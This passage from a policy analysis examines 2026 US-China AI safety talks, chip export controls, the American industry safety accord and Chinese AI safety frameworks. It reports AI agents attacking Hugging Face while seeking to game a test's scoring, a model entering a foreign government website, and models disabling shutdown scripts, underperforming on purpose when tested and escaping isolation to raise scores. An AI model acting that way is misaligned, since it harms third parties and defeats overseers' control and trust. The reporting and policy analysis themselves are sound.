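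Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

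In May, Bessent spoke of keeping models away from dangerous people. By November he was also speaking of people keeping command of the models, which is much closer to concern about loss of control. But the phrase is vague, and tests before release could be for help with cyberattacks or for a tendency to evade oversight. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list either topic. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other planned talks would also concern managing misuse.

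### Three claims about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The public record of what they said about AI comes mainly from Chinese accounts of Xi's remarks and from what Trump and Bessent told American reporters.

Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times 2026, citing Xinhua). He was calling for action by both governments, not reporting an agreement. In September Xi had spoken of misuse, so the remark may show a change of emphasis, but his government has used the principle of human control since 2023.

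Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted by the news aggregator BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at the White House the next day. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", although he had spoken against strong rules on AI during the same trip.

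These remarks go further than Trump did in September, but they don't specify whether the guardrails would apply to companies, armies or exports, or whether they would be laws or informal practices. The Global Times account doesn't mention guardrails or regulation.

Bessent made the most specific claim. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he described the agreement in three ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes all three. The table applies the most natural reading of each to some simple cases, though other readings are possible.

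| Bessent's wording | A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | AI picks the targets in an operation that a general has approved | AI begins an offensive by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Forbidden | Forbidden unless a person takes part in choosing targets | Forbidden |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
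| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Armed forces already use guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because people would be too slow, so the presidents probably didn't mean the broadest version. The narrowest version would require very little, since no government is known to want AI to start a war. The choice of targets matters most in practice, and the three versions differ on it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the similar question of whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

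Beijing has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. According to Centrum.cz, the foreign ministry's report of the meeting repeats the principle of human control but does not mention specific limits on military systems. The White House did not confirm his account in writing either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* states that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and the White House did not answer a request for comment from The Epoch Times. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had yet explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

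Bessent leads the AI talks and had just returned from Shenzhen, so he was in a position to know what the presidents said. His account fits with Xi's remark about human control and with the Lima statement, and the presidents probably agreed on something like it in conversation. But the understanding he described covers far more military activity than the Lima statement, and there is far less evidence for it. Both governments put the Lima commitment in writing within a day or so. Until China confirms the military understanding, Bessent's account is evidence that the presidents discussed the subject, but not that they agreed on wording.

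Even a firm agreement of this kind would mainly restrain generals from handing decisions to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations, whatever they are. A person would then still be involved in the decision, as Bessent's wording requires, but might contribute nothing to it.

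### Did the November round take place?

Shortly after the Shenzhen meeting, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue round for 27 November. No second source is known to have confirmed that date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. In it, Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

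By 4 December, there were no reports that the round had taken place. The officials may have postponed it or met without announcing it. Postponement seems somewhat more likely, because Xinhua reported the New York exchange within a day. Either government could count the presidents' conversation on 19 November as the promised exchange, but neither is known to have done so. If there was no meeting, the governments missed the only date they had set for their work on AI.

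The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) notes that the two countries' trade truce will expire on 10 January 2027, and that they are still arguing about Chinese supplies of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Bessent and He handle trade as well as AI, so they will have to divide their attention between AI, tariffs and minerals.

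### Mythos, Hugging Face and the reasons officials gave

Mythos was the first of two episodes that alarmed people in 2026. The second came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

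Officials worried about what criminals could do with Mythos, whereas at Hugging Face the agents themselves chose a target outside the test. The Hugging Face attack is therefore a much better example of AI acting outside human direction, though a limited one, because OpenAI could contain the agents once it had identified them. OpenAI also disclosed that in June, during internal training and testing, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

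The unnamed officials in May gave Mythos as the reason for reviving the talks, and Bessent discussed it in the same interview as the protocol against non-state actors. No official cites Hugging Face in the published accounts of the New York, Washington and Shenzhen meetings, but outsiders have connected it to the talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, pointed to the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems when she called the long gap in official talks remarkable. She is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the Brookings dialogue.

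The officials' silence about Hugging Face is only weak evidence that they didn't care. American officials had little reason to remind a Chinese delegation that a leading American company had failed to contain its own agents, and Xi would have embarrassed his host by raising it.

In May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, and American officials were already considering an emergency channel, so the July attack cannot have prompted either idea. It could have made the channel more urgent or changed what officials wanted from it. Bessent and Xi both spoke first of misuse and later of human control, which fits this possibility. But neither is known to have explained the change, and with so few statements to compare, it could be accidental.

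The record is fairly clear about why the talks resumed but much less clear about what followed. Officials said they returned to the talks because they feared misuse of AI, a fear prompted by Mythos. Concern about loss of control may have been added to the agenda by the autumn, after the talks had already begun.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

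A working channel could be useful even if the two governments agreed on nothing else about AI. Suppose an American company is testing a group of agents, and some of them escape and break into a Chinese electricity supplier's network. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers and suspect the US government. Through the channel, Washington could quickly tell them that a test had gone wrong and how to block the agents. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by The Straits Times, that it was unclear how either government would assure the other "a deliberate attack was not underway". A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China had given a similar warning in the spring or early summer.

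In this example, the channel could stop the accident from turning into a conflict, though it would not prevent the loss of control. Governments could therefore want the channel because they feared escalation, even if they did not believe AI would ever become impossible to stop.

The two governments have not published a threshold for when an incident is serious enough to report. They could define it by harm, by what the AI did, or by whether the incident crossed a border. A threshold based on harm might exclude the Australian intrusion, which apparently did little harm even though a model entered a foreign government's system without permission. A rule limited to cross-border incidents would exclude the attack on Hugging Face, in which an American company's agents attacked another American company. A threshold based on behaviour would cover both but could also produce many trivial reports.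 Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to AFP whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

It is also unclear which government would have to report an incident. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents involving its own models. If a Chinese company publishes a model for anyone to download and a copy causes damage from a server in Brazil, the Chinese government may not know. MacCarthy and Schonander include such openly available models among the issues the dialogue has to settle.

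Neither government has named the people who would take calls on the AI line, and a call could go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The people on the AI line would also need enough technical knowledge to judge a report quickly and enough authority to act on it. Asia Society found that the Geneva channel lacked people with both.

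A government cannot warn anyone about an incident until it knows what happened, and the developer will usually know first. Even the developer may be slow to find out. OpenAI's report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week. An incident channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies monitor their systems and report quickly.

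Both governments have also left open what each must do after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's article points out that they would have to decide how soon to report, which information to share and what should happen if one of them fails to report. It adds that without reports, nobody can build up a record of cases and learn how these incidents develop.

The information matters because a government could use the channel to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese official thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an American accident or a deliberate American operation. If Washington would always report an accident but would also claim an accident in 40% of deliberate operations, its message raises the probability of an accident from 50% to only about 71%, so a telephone call alone may not reassure the official. If Washington also hands over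 computer logs that it could convincingly fake in only 10% of deliberate operations, the probability rises to about 91%.

Sharing logs would also expose secrets about how a company's models and defences work. Kyle Chan suggests in EconoTimes that the two governments start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a more complete model than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try at once to make it harmless. Washington and Beijing have published no rules for AI that set out which incidents to report, how quickly to report them and what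 to do next.

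## Has concern about loss of control changed what the United States does?

Concern about loss of control has changed some of what the US government asks of American AI companies, but not how it competes with China. The Biden administration named loss of control in its rules for developers, and Trump cancelled those rules on his first day back in office. In late 2026, his administration nonetheless got six companies to promise to watch for models entering computer systems unexpectedly. Officials have given military or commercial reasons for chip policy instead.

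| American measure | Main dangers it names | Is loss of control one of them? | How it treats China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 to December 2024 | Chinese military modernisation | No | Rival |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI that evades oversight | Yes | Competitor to engage on safety |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, spying, AI that acts maliciously by itself | Yes | Mostly rival |
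| Worldwide chip rule, January 2025 | Advanced AI in the hands of malicious actors | Not in its stated aim | Rival |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Losing the race, weapons, cyberattacks, unpredictable models | Partly | Rival |
| Chip sales rule, January 2026 | Security risks from exports | No | Rival and customer |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Models entering systems unexpectedly | Yes, though not by name | No role |
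| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Evasion of the chip controls | No | Rival |

### Safety rules and chip controls under Biden

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had needed at the time, to tell the government about the training, its protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of its safety tests. The order gave three examples of what a dangerous model might do: help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or allow the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

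That put loss of control beside misuse in a binding American document. But a company that filed its reports could still build whatever it liked, so the order reduced some corporate secrecy without slowing American development. The order was also fairly open towards Beijing, since the government was to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". At the same time, the Commerce Department was to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, an early sign of the concern behind the November 2026 rule.

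Biden then issued a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024, three weeks before he met Xi in Lima. It directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, with their developers' consent, for whether they could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also required officials to consider whether a model could act maliciously by itself or automate the development of other models. A companion document barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. That ban is broader than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on. Most of the memorandum, though, was about adopting AI faster than rivals and protecting American laboratories from those rivals' spies.

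The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, before ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023, so those warnings can't have caused them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes their purpose as countering China's purchases of technology to modernise its armed forces. In October 2023, the Commerce Department changed how it measured chips, to catch products that had stayed just below the old limits, and extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, called the chips "critical for military advantage".

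The timing of the later rules suggests that the AI talks did not soften American policy. The Bureau published the *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) nineteen days after the Lima meeting. A week before leaving office, Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It also controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work and that a thief could copy. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025), the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to those who accepted safety and security conditions.

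One reasonable argument for chip controls is that they help prevent loss of control. On this view, a country with a big lead has time to be careful, so the United States should slow China down and then use the time gained to go slower itself. Biden's officials gained some time, but neither they nor Trump's officials have asked American companies to use it to slow down.

### What Trump dropped and what he kept

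Biden's executive order was his main domestic measure against loss of control. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which ended the reporting duties. Three days later, Trump signed an order that described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute but kept it testing models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about winning a "race to achieve global dominance", and includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. But the plan also says that experts poorly understand the inner workings of frontier models, and calls for government research on explaining and controlling them, because armed forces can't easily rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. This reasoning suggests that the administration wants the research more to make AI reliable than to prevent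 a loss of control.

Trump has both loosened and tightened controls on chips. In May 2025, his officials said they would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but they left the older controls on China in place. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that officials also warned data centres about training models for Chinese companies where the work might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, if the US government received 25%. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials had previously refused such sales by default. Since January 2026, they have judged each application on its merits.

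This was a concession of a kind, since Washington let a rival buy something it had withheld. But Trump's terms were commercial, and selling chips does not obviously help keep AI under human control. He defended the policy in November 2026 by saying that China would otherwise make its own chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none. China has not bought many. Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of H200 orders, according to the Indian newspaper Mint.

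### How the November rule works

The older controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but were less clear about whether those companies could rent them. Renters use the chips by remote access, sending their data and programs over the internet to someone else's data centre and getting the results back. In January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of several cloud companies, and that much of Malaysia's rapid growth in data centres served Chinese firms.

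The Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November 2026 to restrict remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide computing power above a set limit to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with.

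An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is consistent if each of those scores a little over twice as much as an H100.

If a Malaysian data centre wants to rent 900 H100s to a Chinese app company, the chips' supplier needs a licence, which officials may refuse. The 900 chips have a combined score of about 14.2 million. This requirement does not apply to 500 chips, which have a combined score of about 7.9 million. The centre can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between linked sites, because the rule counts them together. Renting them out through a Singaporean company doesn't avoid it either. Katten's *Commerce Department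 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for Chinese companies.

Chips already installed can need a licence too. If the Malaysian centre buys its chips for local customers and takes on the Chinese company a year later, it has to apply for one then. A centre that was already renting above the limit has 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers have to ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and they must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

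A separate requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that chips will end up with unauthorised buyers. It applies whoever the local customer is, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments every month. The remote-access limit also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users.

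The limit is low for training a frontier model. At an assumed efficiency of 40%, a company renting 12 million points of computing power would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that triggered Biden's reporting requirement. It could still run finished models for many customers, and it could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. The rule therefore slows Chinese developers more than Chinese users of AI.

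The restriction on remote access may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside the export regulations, and had urged Congress to pass a law extending its authority. The House passed such a bill in January, but the administration acted before the Senate did.

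### The same officials, talking and restricting

The rule, meant to cut Chinese companies off from American computing power, came out on the day Trump left for Asia and took effect on 19 November, when he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the AI talks with China, so the same department is involved in both cooperation and competition. In September, two months before the rule, he said that the United States wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

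Bessent evidently sees no contradiction. TechRadar reports his view that military safeguards would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage, and that American laboratories have to keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. The Commerce Department justified the rule, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, by saying that nobody should get around existing restrictions through other countries or use sensitive technology to threaten US national security. A Chinese model that escaped its developers would also threaten national security, but nothing in the statement suggests that officials had this in mind.

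A scandal may have prompted the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. VOA reports that Rush Doshi, who handled China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks the controversy drove the rule. If so, the rule is weaker evidence of a considered decision to put chips ahead of cooperation on AI, though Trump still let it be issued three days before he met Xi.

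Concern for good relations with China may have held back other restrictions. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. This is a small example of the restraint one would expect from the common-threat message, but the risk was to the wider relationship, which rested on a trade truce.

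China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed. The summit went ahead anyway. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Bessent was beside Trump at the talks, and that China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had spent much of their time protesting against chip controls. The 2026 talks seem harder to disrupt, since a new control did not stop them, but they gave Washington no reason to hold the control back.

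### The appeals to slow down

The most direct American test of the common-threat message came from inside the AI industry. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic adopted the first step by itself. The other two require companies, and then countries, to act together, so the government faced a concrete request that would clearly mean slower AI development.

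Amodei is more credible than most campaigners because slower development would cost his own company sales, but he still has an interest in the outcome. If every company slowed down equally, the leading ones, including Anthropic, would stay ahead.

Trump rejected the idea before he met Xi on 24 September. In a post that morning, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was also China's position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi's remarks at the White House later that day don't fit Trump's description. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", the principle he would repeat in Shenzhen.

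At the APEC meeting on 19 November, Trump extended his refusal to international rules, telling leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In the same speech, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. The next day in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi and explained why: "Problem is, it may be too super."

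Trump can oppose global rules and accept guardrails with Xi without much contradiction, because a global body could tell the United States what to do, while an arrangement between two presidents gives each of them a veto. The administration had already voted against even a UN advisory panel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in China's own account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, so Beijing wanted people to know that he was willing.

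"Too super" is probably the closest Trump has come to naming loss of control, and he said it to reporters at home, where it did nothing to please Xi. But the remark was brief and could mean several things. KJZZ notes that he also faced midterm voters in both parties who disliked the unchecked building of data centres, and growing technology outages that had led him to replace the White House cyber director. Either pressure could make a president more open to guardrails.

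### The administration's case

Trump and his officials argue that the United States is safer if it leads in AI. They say rules made abroad could hold it back in the race with China, and VOA quotes Trump as saying such rules would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". If China then took the lead, they argue, Americans would face whatever Chinese companies and soldiers chose to do with more powerful systems. In their view, prosecutors can deal with people who abuse AI at home. Vice President Vance has also said that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

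Much of this is reasonable as an argument against slowing down alone, and it follows the racer's logic in the prisoner's dilemma. It works less well against slowing down together. Trump said before the September meeting that he would leave things as they were, so he ruled out joint limits without finding out what China would accept. His post didn't raise the serious objection that nobody would be able to check whether China was complying.

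The trust in prosecutors is harder to defend. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department memorandum of 13 October that sets up a group to combat misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations and people engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. All of these involve someone who means to do harm. When a company's agents break into another company by themselves, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, prosecutors may find carelessness but no criminal intent, and they act only after the damage is done.

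Industry warnings continued after Shenzhen. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than themselves, VOA reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development. Her party can't set the administration's policy, but its midterm gains make the subject harder to ignore.

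### Do safety measures at home count?

A defender of the common-threat message can reply that restraint towards China is the wrong test. If American officials make American AI safer because they fear losing control of it, the fear has changed what they do, and everybody benefits, including the Chinese. This reply has some merit. In February 2025, Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. By September 2026, he was helping to present an AI safety accord at the White House.

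*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Officials were considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This first version was thin, and it left companies to decide what their controls should prevent.

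Officials and companies made the AI accord more specific on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By then, the companies are also to announce how they will "monitor the alignment of models" so that they do not get into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". The companies are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, when independent board committees should also review compliance.

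This is the best evidence that concern about loss of control has affected the Trump administration. The wording describes a model doing something that nobody asked it to do, which fits the break-ins that AI companies reported in 2026. The promises also restrain developers, not just their customers. But the restraint is light, since a company can keep its promises and still train its next model as fast as before, and the government has given up nothing.

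Stronger federal oversight may follow. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the force has 120 days to assess the technology's risks and opportunities and recommend how far the federal government should oversee it. Its advice is therefore due around the end of January. Trump has said the force exists to preserve American leadership, so it may recommend very little oversight.

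The domestic measures are evidence of concern but not yet of cooperation, since China has no part in the accord. They could help the two countries cooperate, because the incident channel depends on developers noticing and reporting what their models do. The December milestones cover noticing but don't require developers to report.

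## Has concern about loss of control changed what China does?

Concern about loss of control has changed which risks Chinese regulators tell AI developers to watch for, and it is beginning to change what the regulators require. It has not led Beijing to slow AI development or to stop companies from releasing powerful models for anyone to download. American safety rules changed when a new president took office, whereas Chinese officials have written steadily more about the danger since 2023, mostly in documents with little legal force.

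| Chinese text | Wording closest to loss of control | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI should always remain under human control | Nobody |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | None, but promises a system to oversee AI safety | Party and government bodies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might compete with humans for control | Nobody |
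| Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | AI must be safe, reliable and controllable | Officials, in practice |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | AI should be safe and controllable | Nobody |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | "Preventing loss of control" as a principle | Nobody |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | None, but promises more monitoring of AI risks | The state, in general terms |
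| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Officials, and developers through them |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Models have refused to shut down and have escaped tests | Nobody directly |

### From a principle to a list of behaviours

Xi's 2023 initiative included the principle of human control but did not explain what might threaten that control. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, recalled that the initiative described AI's risks as "unpredictable". The initiative was a proposal to other governments, and its closing clauses call for developing countries to have a bigger say and for the United Nations to discuss a new body on AI.

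The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, mattered more inside China because ministries have to carry out its decisions. The committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, but it listed this beside cybersecurity in a chapter on national security and did not name any particular danger.

Two months later, TC260, the national committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, did name a loss-of-control risk in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which was meant to implement Xi's initiative. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, the committee could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.

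Xi used more general language when he spoke to the Politburo in April 2025. He wanted officials to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies, and to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable". But much of the session was about making China self-reliant in AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China presented to foreign governments that July, was similarly broad. It proposed testing for risks and sharing information about threats, along with a long list of plans for development.

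TC260's second framework made preventing loss of control a principle. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* reports that an addendum called for ultimate human control. Hong Yanqing, a law professor quoted there, said the principle should guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. The committee also used "loss of control" to describe knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons spreading to terrorists. That is misuse, so a Chinese text that mentions "loss of control" may not be about AI acting outside human direction.

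TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, leaves less room for doubt. It describes models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts after users told them to stop, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. It doesn't name a company, but the last example closely resembles the Hugging Face attack. Although officials left that attack out of their public accounts of the US–China talks, Chinese experts had evidently drawn a lesson about loss of control from incidents of this kind.

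The preface goes further and urges people to watch whether self-improving AI will advance faster than humans can foresee or control. Yet the framework makes promoting innovation the "first priority". It proposes research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, but the opening principles set no level of ability at which a developer would have to stop.

### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

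The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official who uses it can mean either or both. In English, AI safety usually means preventing harm from the technology itself, while security usually means protecting something, such as a computer or a state, from an enemy.

The first principle of Framework 3.0, for example, is to hold firmly to the *anquan* bottom line and act promptly against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development.

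A company that reads *anquan* as safety would test whether its AI agent obeys an order to stop and whether it can copy itself, while a company that reads it as security would test whether the agent produces banned political content or sends Chinese data abroad. An agent that avoids every banned subject but disables its own shutdown program would pass the security tests and fail the safety tests.

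The sentence can be read either way because it mentions both national security and human survival. A careful company would run both sets of tests, but one with little time would probably start with the tests for the content rules, which regulators already enforce.

The official English translations hide this overlap by using both "security" and "safe" for *anquan*. In one answer in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), Guo speaks of "development and security", a "bottom line of security" and AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". All three are stock phrases that contain *anquan* in Chinese.

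The broad meaning also lets the drafters count American policy as an AI risk. They list "certain countries" using export controls to cut off chips, software and services among the risks inherent in AI in Framework 3.0. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, adds that the framework covers threats to official ideology and "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to influence how people think. Under this definition, Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is an AI risk. When the two governments agree to discuss AI risks, Chinese negotiators could therefore treat chip controls as part of the agreed topic.

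### Rules for AI agents

The frameworks have some force, though they are only guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed on state television, called Framework 3.0 a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). A company that ignores it risks trouble with the regulators who supervise its other products.

The closest thing to an order about loss of control is the policy on agents that the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. Outlook India reports that developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) gives the policy's full name, which refers to both the orderly use of agents and their "innovative development",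 so the agencies were also promoting the industry they were regulating.

China may adopt a binding rule on AI agents, since officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for their safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the world's first such standard. The appendix on agents in Framework 3.0 suggests what the standard might contain. It describes a system that OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Each agent receives an identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves dangerous operations, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when its work ends.

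These measures would help against some forms of loss of control. If an agent that handles invoices tried to open a new server account, its limited permissions would block it, and its identity would let investigators trace the attempt. The measures would help less if the agent stole a person's password and acted under that person's name. They govern how companies use finished agents and don't limit how capable a model companies may train.

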